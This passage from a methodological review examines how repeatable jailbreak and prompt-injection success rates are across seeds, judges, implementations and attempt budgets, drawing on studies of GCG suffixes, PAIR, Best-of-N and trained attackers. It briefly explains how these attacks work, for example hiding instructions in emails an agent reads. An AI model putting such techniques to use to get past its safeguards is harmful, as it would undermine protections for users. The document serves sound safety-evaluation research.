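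A universal suffix has the same structure. Each run of the search yields one suffix with its own true success rate over the whole population of behaviors. Let τ be the standard deviation of those true rates from run to run. With a single run tested on n behaviors,

Var(ASR) = τ² + [m(1 − m) − τ²]/n.

Only the second term shrinks as the tester adds behaviors. The next table keeps m at 0.74 and assumes, for illustration, that τ is 10 points.

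| Behaviors tested | Total standard deviation, separate searches | Total standard deviation, one shared run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 10.0 |

With 1,000 behaviors, the binomial interval for the shared run would be about 2.7 points either way, but the standard deviation between runs would still be 10 points. Reducing that variation requires repeating the whole run, because averaging S runs divides the between-run variance, τ², by S. Averaging over five independent suffixes would reduce the standard deviation from 10 points to about 4.5.

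*The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced 25 copies of the language model BERT, pretrained with different seeds, and a bootstrap method that resamples both the seeds and the test examples. A proof in the paper shows that, in large samples, one part of the variance shrinks as the number of seeds grows, and the other as the number of examples grows. In a comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias, resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, resampling only the examples gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132. The difference was therefore significant only when the seeds alone were resampled.

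No formula can recover τ from a single run. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for groups of related questions, allow for correlation within a group, but they don't help here because a shared run puts every result in the same group. The deviations from the average then cancel, and the estimated error comes out at essentially zero.

### Shared runs in published tests

*FlipJev* (2026) reports attacks with universal suffixes on models that return a decision about a document. The researchers searched for one suffix on each of nine datasets, and the suffixes changed the decision on 114 of 264 documents (43%) that the searches had not used. The reported interval, 37% to 49%, is what one would get from sampling 264 independent documents, so it doesn't account for the nine searches turning out differently. The paper compares the 43% with 32% for a separate search on each document,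 but the two percentages are not equally repeatable, even if their intervals have similar widths.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 GCG suffixes, made against the small open model Gemma 2 2B, on a full set of harmful instructions. The suffixes varied in strength, but the searches that produced them didn't all target the same behavior. The spread therefore mixes the effect of the target with the effect of the seed and doesn't give a value for τ.

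When an attack uses a trained attacker, results over several seeds can all come from a single training run. *SALSA* (2026) describes a trained generator of suffixes and reports an average ASR of 98.6% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The paper states that the generator stayed fixed and only the sampling from it varied. The five seeds therefore show that this generator performs consistently, but not whether training it again would produce one as good.

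Trained defenses raise the same problem, and some papers repeat the training. *DACE* (2026) compares its defense with a rival, MAGIC, training each with three seeds on one 7-billion-parameter model. The main differences in safety were ten to a hundred times larger than the spread between seeds, so three runs were plenty to establish them. Differences in how often the models complied with harmless requests were small enough that the paper treats them as seed noise. Most of its other tables come from single runs.

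The training run matters more in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ordinary instruction data, five times per setup, and asked each resulting model the same 440 unsafe questions. In the most extreme case, the share of requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. If chance had acted separately on each question, the standard deviation of that share could not have exceeded 2.4 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest of five runs would typically have been less than six points. The nine-point gap suggests that the training seed shifted many answers in the same direction. Part of the gap probably comes from choosing the most extreme case among several setups, with each model saved at several stages.

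The model under attack is itself the product of one training run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models from 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining seeds per set and two seeds for the later safety training. They gave every model the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 responses to each. The choice of data explained 49% of the variance in how often a model broke, the pretraining seed 32% and the safety-training seed 19%. These shares are imprecise (the interval for the pretraining seed is 16% to 59%), but about half the variation seems to come from chance in training. After a change of pretraining seed, the most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the same in only 27% of model pairs.

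This variation doesn't matter to a company that wants to know how safe its one finished model is, because the effects of chance in training are already fixed in that model. Nor does it matter for a claim that a particular suffix works, which can be tested with only that suffix and enough behaviors. The term τ² matters when a paper draws a conclusion about a method, such as that GCG finds strong universal suffixes or that a new kind of safety training lowers the ASR. Most research papers make claims about methods.

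### A shared run can still be stable

A result from a single run can still vary little between runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on a standard set of small photographs. Test accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. If each run had made its errors independently on each image, the standard deviation would have been 0.145 points. Jordan estimates τ² by subtracting the variance that independent errors would produce from the observed variance, with a small correction for the size of the test set. Here τ was only 0.033 points, so the networks were almost equally good overall even though they disagreed about individual images.

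He also checked this by splitting the test images into two halves. Runs that did unusually well on one half did hardly any better than average on the other. An attack researcher with several universal suffixes could run the same check on two halves of the behavior list.

Other training procedures behaved very differently. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and the shared part had a standard deviation of 2.08. The shared part was also larger for image classifiers when the test images differed from the training images. It was 0.257 points on a set of sketches and 0.034 on ordinary photographs. Jailbreak prompts are deliberately unusual inputs, so by analogy τ may be large for trained defenses too. But Jordan didn't study safety, and only repeated runs can show whether it is.

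### Why reinforcement learning has the harder problem

A reinforcement learning score on a single task is a shared-run result. Agarwal and colleagues trained an agent on an Atari game and averaged its score over 100 episodes, all played by the same trained network. If τ is now the standard deviation of true average scores across trained agents, and σ is the typical standard deviation of one agent's scores across episodes, the variance of that average is τ² + σ²/100. Playing 10,000 episodes would nearly eliminate the second term and leave the first unchanged.

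The parallel is looser for an average over many games. Researchers train a separate agent for each Atari game, so a 26-game average contains 26 independent training runs, and some of their luck cancels, as it does across separate jailbreak searches. But 26 is a small number beside the 100 or more behaviors in a typical attack test, and the scores have no natural limit, so no equivalent of the 0.5/√n ceiling applies to them. An unlucky search changes an ASR on 100 behaviors by exactly one point, while an unlucky agent can change an average score by much more. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a few games with extreme scores often dominate the mean.

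So a per-behavior attack is considerably better protected against a lucky seed than the training methods that caused deep reinforcement learning's reproducibility problems. A universal suffix, a trained attacker or a trained defense lacks this protection.

### What the formula assumes

The per-behavior formula requires independent searches, but a test can unintentionally violate that condition. Testing software may reset the random number generator to the same seed before every behavior, so the searches make related choices. A search may also start from a string that worked on an earlier behavior, so chance in the earlier search affects the later one.

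Small correlations matter because they affect every pair of behaviors. If search luck has an average correlation of c between pairs of the n behaviors, the search variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)c. In the example with 100 behaviors, a correlation of just 0.02 would nearly triple the variance and raise the search noise from 2.7 points to 4.7. The noise would also stay above about 3.8 points however many behaviors the tester added, because correlated searches make a per-behavior attack behave partly like a single shared run.

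Repeated runs must also be independent. If two repeats use the same random stream, they replay the same search, so r looks close to 1 and the search noise seems to vanish. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a related defect in an earlier version of their own work, where searches against different defenses shared a random stream. Defenses that didn't affect the search then faced identical attacks, so their results agreed for reasons unrelated to the defenses. The corrected version gives every combination of behavior, defense and repeat its own seed.

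*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states more generally that sources of variance can be separated only if the repeats are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A tester who adjusts the attack after the first run breaks this condition, and so does a company that updates its model between the second and third runs.

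The judge must also stay the same. If it makes random mistakes independently on each response, the formula still works, because p_i simply becomes the probability that the judge records a success. A judge that changes between runs shifts many results at once and adds a shared term. A constant bias is harder to notice because it doesn't appear in the variance at all. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, if a is the true success rate of a single attempt, the expected ASR is

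TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, their expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. More runs and more behaviors would only make that false difference look more certain.

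## How much do jailbreak results change when the attack is run again?

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) say that most papers on jailbreak attacks run one seed and report the success rate as if it were exact, but they give no count. A few groups have run their attacks between three and ten times. For a per-behavior attack, their results can be compared with the ceiling from the variance formula, 0.5/√n, which is the largest standard deviation in the success rate that independent searches on n behaviors can produce. A spread well above this ceiling would mean that the searches tend to succeed or fail together, as the tests of a universal suffix do.

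### Three runs of a genetic search

The search noise of 2.7 points in the worked example comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed, who ran a genetic search three times on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviors against the undefended open model Vicuna-7B. The correlations between pairs of runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, which average 0.62. At a success rate of 74%, this average gives search noise of a little over half the 5-point ceiling.

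They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses far more readily. The attack succeeded on about 15% of behaviors, and the run-to-run correlation averaged only 0.30. They also tried a second kind of attack on Vicuna, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. It succeeded on 22% of behaviors after a median of 24 candidates per behavior, compared with 720 for the genetic search, and its run-to-run correlation was also 0.30. From these numbers, the variance formula gives search noise of 3.0 points on Llama-2 and 3.5 points for the second attack. Both are only slightly larger than 2.7, but they matter more because the success rates are much lower. Two runs of the attack on Llama-2 could plausibly have success rates of 12% and 18%.

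The run-to-run correlation is hard to measure when an attack rarely succeeds. On Llama-2 the three pairs of runs gave 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, because the figure changes a lot when a few behaviors break in one run but not the other. This nearly led Alotaibi and Ahmed to a wrong conclusion. They were testing whether any two safeguards tend to fail on the same behaviors, and used the run-to-run correlation as the threshold a pair had to exceed. After two runs on Llama-2 the threshold was 0.50 and no pair exceeded it, which would have confirmed their result on Vicuna. The third run lowered the threshold to 0.30, and eight of the 21 pairs then exceeded it, though by too little to distinguish from noise.

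The estimate of search noise varies much less than the estimate of the correlation. At a success rate of 15%, correlations of 0.50 and 0.17 imply search noise of 2.5 and 3.2 percentage points. Two runs are therefore enough to put an error bar on a paper's ASR, but more are needed to interpret the correlation.

Against strong defenses, the success rate varies by only a small absolute amount between runs. In three runs by Alotaibi and Ahmed, attacks on Vicuna through a stack of seven safeguards succeeded on 3, 2 and 2 of 100 behaviors. But at rates this low, one more success can raise the reported rate by half. The best single safeguard in the stack let through 3% of attacks, so their comparison couldn't show whether it or the full stack was safer.

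### Ten runs of GCG and PAIR

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran GCG, PAIR and a template attack on 200 HarmBench behaviors, using ten seeds per test. The template attack picks at random from eight fixed ways of disguising a request. They mainly study how much computation an attack needs, but they also report success rates for ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

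The 95% interval around the ten-run average was ±2 points or less in 27 of the 28 combinations of attack and model, and ±3 points in the other. These intervals are for the average, and individual runs vary more. With ten runs, the half-width of the interval is 2.26 standard errors, and the standard error is the standard deviation between runs divided by √10. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.4 times the half-width, or 2.8 points for an interval of ±2.

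The ceiling on the standard deviation for 200 behaviors is 3.5 points. The one interval of ±3, for GCG against a model called Tulu3-DPO, implies 4.2, which looks too large, but rounding can explain it, since a half-width of 2.5 also rounds to 3 and implies almost exactly 3.5. The true spread could be smaller than any of these figures, because Ehghaghi and colleagues say they resampled the behaviors as well as averaging over seeds. If the resampling widened the intervals, part of their width comes from the choice of behaviors.

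Many differences between models were far larger than the spread between seeds. GCG succeeded on 36% of behaviors against Qwen3-4B and 67% against Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning for safety. The choice of attack seed can't explain that 31-point gap. But there is only one SafeRL model, so the result applies to that model under a short GCG search, not to safety training in general. Smaller differences, such as GCG's 52% against Tulu3-DPO and 54% against the next version of Tulu3, were within the spread between seeds.

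These GCG searches were also short, with at most ten steps of 128 candidates each. That is 1,280 candidates per behavior, about one two-hundredth of the 256,000 queries in a common configuration. Such short runs can't show whether longer searches would be more or less repeatable. Repeatability might rise because more behaviors would break in every run, or it might fall if many resistant behaviors went from no chance of breaking to an even chance.

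### Repeated attacks on agents

*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read during its work, such as an email, and tries to make the agent do something its user never asked for. The paper compared two automated ways of writing these instructions, testing both on four models with three seeds. Each test covered 81 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, with a separate search for each combination.

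The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.7 to 5.8 points, against a ceiling of 5.6. Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation, and a true value of about 3 points could produce an estimate of 5.8. That result therefore doesn't show that searches in the same run tended to succeed or fail together. The eight results are more informative together. On average, the variance between seeds was 47% of the binomial variance, m(1 − m)/n. This share is 1 − r in the variance formula, so the run-to-run correlation r was roughly 0.5. That is close to the 0.62 for the genetic search on Vicuna, even though the attacks, the targets and the definition of success all differed.

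Results varied most for the older of the two attacks, the paper's baseline, on a model called Muse-Glimmer-30B. The main results list a success rate of 23.5% for this attack, from one run, but its average over the three seeds was 30.0%. Lee and colleagues' new attack averaged 73.7% on the same model, so the low baseline did not change their conclusion. It would have mattered a great deal if the new attack had been only five or six points better.

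Chance also affected a headline number in *SALSA*. The main results report a 96% success rate, which is lower than the rate in any of the five separate runs that repeated the attack with different sampling seeds. Those five runs averaged 98.6% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which is only possible with 100 prompts if each run scored at least 97%. That standard deviation is well below 0.5/√n, but the binomial standard error at a 98.6% success rate is only 1.2 points, so the spread is nearly the most we would expect if each prompt succeeded or failed independently.

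The next table compares these results with the ceiling, which the papers don't do. Each ceiling is 0.5/√n, and the spreads for the first four rows are calculated from the published correlations and intervals.

| Study and attack | Runs | Behaviors | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, genetic search, Vicuna | 3 | 100 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
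| Alotaibi and Ahmed, genetic search, Llama-2 | 3 | 100 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, attacker model, Vicuna | 3 | 100 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues, three attacks | 10 | 200 | 0 to about 4 | 3.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, two prompt injections | 3 | 81 | 0.7 to 5.8 | 5.6 |
| *SALSA*, fixed generator | 5 | 100 | 1.1 | 5.0 |

No result is clearly above its ceiling, so there is no sign that chance variation is strongly correlated across separate searches. The evidence is thin because most rows come from three or five runs, and a weak correlation could easily go unnoticed. But a spread of tens of points, like those between training runs in deep reinforcement learning, would have been obvious even with so few runs.

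### Can a new seed change the ASR by 50 points?

Monteuuis and colleagues report much larger differences. They attacked five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which works up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation. They used two sizes of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as judges. Across five seeds, the highest and lowest success rates differed by up to 20 points in most configurations. For Best-of-N with the larger judge, the difference reached 50 points.

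Whether this is surprising depends on how many prompts each run used. The paper's discussion of seeds says 10, but its appendix on confidence intervals says 1,000. With 10 prompts, the standard error of a run's success rate is at most 15.8 points. If each prompt had an even chance of success, five seeds would differ by 50 points or more about one time in four, so the seed results would need no special explanation. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be at most 1.6 points, and five seeds would typically differ by less than four points. A 20-point difference would then be strong evidence that something affected all the prompts in a run together.

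The seed experiment probably used ten prompts, not 1,000. The prompts come from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful behaviors, so it could not have supplied 1,000 different ones. The paper's success rates (96%, 80%, 86% and 32%) are also all multiples of 2%, as they would be if ten prompts and five seeds gave 50 results. The number of prompts also affects the paper's error bars. For a success rate of 80%, the interval is about 1 percentage point either way with 5,000 results and about 11 points with 50.

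Both versions of the calculation count every pair of prompt and seed as a separate observation. That overstates the precision of any claim about harmful requests in general, because five runs on one prompt provide less information than one run on each of five prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed pool their runs in the same way. Their interval for the undefended model, 69% to 79%, treats three runs on each of 100 behaviors as 300 independent attempts. By the variance formula, that margin of 5 points either way is too narrow for a claim about similar requests in general, where it should be about 7 points, and too wide for a claim about these 100 behaviors, where it should be about 3.

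Monteuuis and colleagues found that the attacks kept the same order across seeds, and they conclude that a paper making only qualitative comparisons need not report the seed. For absolute success rates, they advise averaging over at least three seeds. The first recommendation seems too lenient, because a test with ten prompts can only rank attacks reliably if their success rates are far apart, and many published comparisons involve gaps of a few points. PAIR and TAP varied less between seeds than Best-of-N, which the researchers attribute to PAIR and TAP's step-by-step refinement, but with so few prompts that difference is also uncertain.

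### The judge's own randomness

Some of the variation between runs comes from the judge, which may give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues found that this inconsistency could affect the ASR more than the attack seed did. They ran the judge on each jailbreak up to ten times and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". In their standard setup, with the judge at temperature 0.5, requiring ten harmful verdicts rather than one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. At temperature zero, the number of verdicts made no difference.

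At a judge temperature of 1, the ASR was 15 to 54 points lower than at zero. The largest drop was for Crescendo, from 86% to 32% with ten verdicts. The paper's introduction describes this effect as an increase, but the detailed results show a decrease. The ASR fell because an attack counted as successful only if every verdict was "harmful". If a judge called a response harmful 90% of the time, all ten verdicts would be "harmful" only 35% of the time (0.9^10). The 54-point drop therefore comes from both the judge's randomness and this strict rule. Most papers ask for one verdict, so a random judge would affect their results much less.

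Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the judge's randomness under more ordinary conditions. Their judge was a language model that scored each response against a written rubric at temperature zero. When they sent it the same request twice, its score changed in 17.6% of 6,474 pairs, and its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed in 4.7%. If each response were judged only once, this disagreement would add a standard deviation of about 1.5 points to an ASR on 100 behaviors. They reduced this variation by taking the majority of five verdicts on each response.

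They also checked how much of the disagreement between runs came from the grader. When they graded all the responses from one run twice, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.62 for two separate runs of the attack. The grader therefore accounted for 7% of the variance, while everything that changes between runs, including the grading, accounted for 38%. This makes the grader responsible for roughly a fifth of the disagreement, and the search and the target's responses for the rest. The split is approximate because 0.93 is an average over tests with different safeguards in place.

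The grader sometimes refused to grade a response, which could have distorted the ASR more than either kind of noise. This happened for 240 of 8,003 responses. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent those to a second grader, which judged 167 of them to be successful attacks. Software that records a missing verdict as a failed attack would have lowered the ASR by 7 to 9 points for most of the defenses. Repeating the attack would not have revealed this error, because the grader would have refused similar responses in every run.

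One of the two authors then labeled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, concentrating on the difficult ones. Replacing the grader's verdicts with these labels raised the ASR by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard, but changed the run-to-run correlation only from 0.62 to 0.59. The estimate of repeatability therefore depended little on who judged the responses.

### Temperature zero is not fully repeatable

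Greedy decoding, which most jailbreak research relies on, is less repeatable than many people believe. Alotaibi and Ahmed resubmitted 700 unchanged prompts from their attacks using greedy decoding, and 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. The differing responses typically matched the originals for about 450 characters, then diverged but remained equally coherent.

The same prompt can produce different responses when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. The computer processes several prompts together in a batch, and the makeup of the batch slightly changes the rounding in its arithmetic. That small change can determine which token the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Agarwal and colleagues' training runs with identical seeds diverged for a similar reason.

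Commercial services can be even less predictable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent about 20 harmless prompts, such as requests for a capital city, a short program or a haiku, to two Claude models ten times each at temperature zero. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers didn't send jailbreaks because they believed doing so would break the provider's terms of service, so the experiment doesn't show how often a refusal would turn into a harmful answer. It also counts any difference in wording as a mismatch, whereas a jailbreak test would treat two differently worded refusals as the same result.

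For per-behavior attacks, this kind of randomness does little harm to the statistics, because it acts on each response separately and the variance formula already includes it. It mainly affects claims about individual jailbreaks. A published prompt that worked once at temperature zero may fail when someone else tries it on the same model with the same settings.

### Repeats of universal suffixes and trained attackers

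The evidence on shared-run results is much weaker. The most extensive data on universal suffixes come from *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, which tested 1,200 GCG suffixes on 741 harmful instructions. Each suffix had been optimized on a single AdvBench behavior. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. With 741 instructions, chance in individual tests could add a standard deviation of at most 1.8 percentage points to a suffix's success rate, so the suffixes clearly differ in strength.

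An unknown share of that difference comes from the suffixes' different target behaviors, and some suffixes may also be unfinished. SALSA, which trained its generator on the released version of this collection, describes it as containing both final suffixes and ones saved partway through a search. Still, AdvBench has only about 520 behaviors, so some of the 1,200 suffixes must share a target. If those came from different seeds, comparing them would give a first estimate of the seed's effect.

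The same paper includes a small experiment with repeated seeds. The researchers ran GCG separately on each of ten instructions to get ten suffixes, then ran it on all ten instructions together, which is the usual way to make a universal suffix. They repeated this with three seeds on each of three models and checked whether any of the separate suffixes beat the joint one on new instructions. On Gemma 2 none did with any seed, and on Qwen2.5 at least one did with every seed. On Llama 3.1 at least one did with two seeds and none did with the third, so a paper with a single run could have reported either result. The results table lists the number of wins but not each joint suffix's success rate, so we can't tell how much the joint suffixes varied between seeds.

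The 84% success rate of Zou and colleagues' universal suffix is hard to interpret because these studies don't show whether a second seed would typically have given 80% or 50%.

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning most closely match the original problem, because both the attack and its training are random. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to change a few words of a prompt so that the target would comply. They report standard errors of about 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points for the share of responses that remained safe. They calculated these errors by dividing the test data into ten parts, and the values are close to what the binomial formula gives for 100 prompts. The errors measure uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not how much the results would change if the attacker were trained again.

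The trained attacker beat an untrained version in all six combinations of target and judge, by 0.4 to 19.5 points. All six results come from the same trained attacker, so if its training run was unusually lucky, all six would be higher as a result. They are therefore weaker evidence for the training method than wins by six separately trained attackers would be.

While choosing their settings, Chen and colleagues trained attackers with 99 combinations of reward, weighting and number of words changed, and tested each on the same 50 prompts. The share of responses that remained safe had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across the 99, which is less than chance on individual prompts could produce by itself. But four of these attackers tied at 68% on those prompts and left between 2% and 22% of responses safe on separate prompts, so the small standard deviation is weak evidence that retraining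 has little effect. Since the attackers also had different settings, it's impossible to tell how much of the gap on the separate prompts is due to chance in training. Training several attackers with identical settings would answer the question, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

The nine-point range across Fraser and colleagues' five fine-tuning runs is a better measure of how much results vary by chance in training, but that variation is in the model under attack. The runs also used ordinary fine-tuning on small models, so the range for a dedicated safety method could be larger or smaller.

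### What these studies leave unmeasured

None of these studies repeats a full-length GCG search with many seeds on a fixed list of behaviors, even though GCG is a standard baseline for newer attacks. Such a study seems feasible for many academic groups. In SALSA, GCG with its default settings took an average of 367 seconds per prompt on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, running ten seeds on 200 behaviors would take about 200 hours of computing.

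Frontier models are harder to study. Monteuuis and colleagues left out commercial models because of the providers' terms of service. Chen and colleagues tested two OpenAI models but avoided more advanced ones because, they said, even a few harmful prompts could get their account banned. For SALSA's attack, each additional seed on a commercial model would have required paying for another 10,000 responses, and the researchers decided to spend their budget elsewhere. Companies that test their own models don't have to worry about terms of service or account bans, so they are better placed than outside researchers to publish repeated runs.

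Among these studies, only Lee and colleagues' test of prompt injections repeated attack runs on a commercial model, GPT-5.1. Their new attack succeeded on 65.8% of the 81 combinations, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points over three seeds. They ran the same attack once on GPT-5.6-Luna, a later model that resisted much better, and it succeeded on 7 of the 81 combinations, or 8.6%. Search noise at that rate could be as large as 3.1 points, more than a third of the reported figure.

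## Which choices move a reported success rate more than the seed does?

With a separate search for each of 100 behaviors, two runs that differ only in seed should have success rates within about 14 points of each other 95% of the time at the maximum variance the formula allows, and within 8 to 10 points at the noise levels Alotaibi and Ahmed measured. Changing the attack's code, the number of tries or the judge can shift the success rate much more, even when the attack's name and target model stay the same.

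### The same attack in different code

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 HarmBench behaviors. They kept the attack's main settings fixed and varied details that papers often leave out, including the chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply), the filter that removes suffixes no user could type, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. They consider every version a reasonable way to run the same test.

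The five versions with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) had success rates from 71% to 85%. The researchers list only one rate per version, so seeds may explain part of that range. Five runs of an identical attack would typically span about 7 percentage points if the run-to-run correlation were 0.5, and about 10 if it were zero. Seeds can't plausibly explain the low rate of the sixth version, which had no system prompt and succeeded on 47% of behaviors.

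A second experiment measured the effect of one small bug. Llama-2-7B-Chat starts every reply with a whitespace token. GCG searches for a suffix that makes a chosen opening more likely, so its code has to include that token in the opening. After 250 steps, the attack succeeded on 91% of behaviors with the token and 63% without it. This 28-point gap is about four times the largest standard deviation that seeds could give the difference between two runs. The bug causes no error message, and software often strips the whitespace when it displays the reply. A lab that made this mistake would report that the model was much safer than it is.

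The opening an attack aims for can also bias the result. HarmBench supplies one for each behavior, and nearly all of them follow the same pattern. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model whose own compliant answers usually begin differently is harder to steer toward that pattern, so it looks more robust than it is. A defense's training can have the same effect. R2D2, which was trained against GCG, holds up fairly well against AutoDAN, which aims for the same openings, but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them much less.

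Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, tested how closely published success rates can be reproduced when someone else writes the code. They built a system in which one language model plans an implementation from a paper, a second writes it and a third audits it. The system re-implemented 30 attacks, 22 of them with help from official code. The researchers then tested each attack on the dataset and target model from its paper, using the original judge where they could.

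The reproduced rates averaged 0.26 points higher than the published ones, with 14 attacks above, 14 below and two the same. Individual gaps ranged from 16 points below to 20 above, and their average size was 5.7 points. Chance could explain much of that average. More than half of the reproduced rates are even whole numbers, as they would be in tests of 50 behaviors. At a true rate of 85% and a run-to-run correlation of 0.5, two runs on 50 behaviors would differ by about four points on average because of the seed alone. Gaps of 16 or 20 points are much harder to explain by the seed alone.

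The near-zero average also depends on a one-sided rule. Fang and colleagues gave an extra round of debugging to attacks that fell more than ten points short of their published rates, but not to attacks that overshot. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, this round cut the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Five of them improved, but ISA stayed 16 points short even though its main logic already matched the official code. The researchers suspect differences in message formatting and length limits. Without the extra round, the average for all 30 attacks would have been about two points lower, slightly below the published rates.

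Official code made a much bigger difference. For five attacks, the team compared versions written from the paper alone with versions that also drew on the official code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The papers had reported 77.0%. For one complicated attack, GTA, the code added 48.6 points. Reinforcement learning researchers had faced the same problem, since their baseline scores depended on the codebase. A group that re-implements an older attack from its paper may get a weak version, and then report that a new attack beats it or that a new defense stops it.

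Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten target models with a single judge. On GPT-5.1, success rates ranged from 0% to 94% across attacks. Attacks that draw many candidate prompts averaged 50.9% on that model, compared with 26.8% for attacks that adapt to the target's replies. On GPT-4 the order was reversed, with many-candidate attacks averaging 45.0% and adaptive attacks 71.5%. A ranking of attacks on one target model may therefore not hold on another, even if it is based on many seeds.

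### The number of tries

An attack with more tries succeeds on more behaviors, even if no single try becomes more effective. If each independent attempt has a probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% over 90 independent attempts, the limit in PAIR's original tests.

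The formula for the chance of at least one success in several responses applies to a single behavior, so putting an average success rate into it gives the wrong answer. DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in a fictional story, succeeded on 32% of 50 behaviors against Vicuna when Nguyen and colleagues allowed one response per behavior. If every behavior had the same 32% chance, five responses would have raised the rate to 85%. The observed rate was 66%, presumably because some behaviors were much harder than others.

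Two models can have the same average success rate with one try per request and very different rates with 49. Suppose each gives a harmful answer 20% of the time. If the first always complies with a fifth of the requests and always refuses the rest, its ASR stays at 20% however many tries are allowed. If the second has a 20% chance of complying with each request on each try, its ASR after 49 tries is over 99%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. As they made its sampling more random, the success rate for a single response mostly stayed near 20%, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose because more requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one. This makes it difficult to predict the success rate with many tries from the average with a few.

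Some published comparisons give one attack hundreds of chances and another only one. Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B-Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. Their method drew eight responses at each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one response, using the last suffix from a 500-step search. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of GCG's intermediate suffixes rather than only the last one.

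The simplest baseline is to repeat the request unchanged. With 50 responses per request, Llama 2 7B gave at least one successful response to 83% of a set of 160 requests. In an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods on the same set, the best method scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries. The two evaluations used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the 17 methods scored below 60%. Without this baseline, a reader can't tell how much of a method's success comes from its prompts and how much from the extra tries.

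*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks under the same limit on calls to the target model, counting each response as one call. Three of the attacks use a few fixed templates and soon run out of new prompts. The table gives results for five of the other eight on JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors, averaged over five target models. In ReNeLLM, a language model rewrites the request and places it inside another task. Rainbow Teaming builds a collection of strategies and then applies them. The number in brackets is the attack's rank among the eight.

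| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% (1) | 16.4% (2) | 9.2% (3) | 2.2% (6) | 0.8% (8) |
| 5 | 83.8% (1) | 36.4% (2) | 27.2% (4) | 24.4% (6) | 29.8% (3) |
| 10 | 92.4% (1) | 45.2% (2) | 38.4% (3) | 33.4% (6) | 36.8% (4) |
| 30 | 97.8% (1) | 59.6% (2=) | 59.6% (2=) | 55.0% (4) | 43.0% (6) |
| 100 | 99.4% (1) | 71.6% (4) | 78.6% (2) | 77.2% (3) | 54.4% (6) |

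TAP beats Best-of-N by 9 points at five calls but trails it by 7 points at 100 calls. Each average covers 500 combinations of model and behavior, so if the attacks run independently on each behavior, seed variation would give the difference between two attacks a standard deviation of at most 3.2 points. The reversal is probably real. PAIR's rise from last place to third is less certain, because only 5.4 points separate third place from sixth at five calls. He and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for some of their curves by resampling the behaviors. They acknowledge that these intervals leave out the variation from rerunning the attacks and from disagreement between judges.

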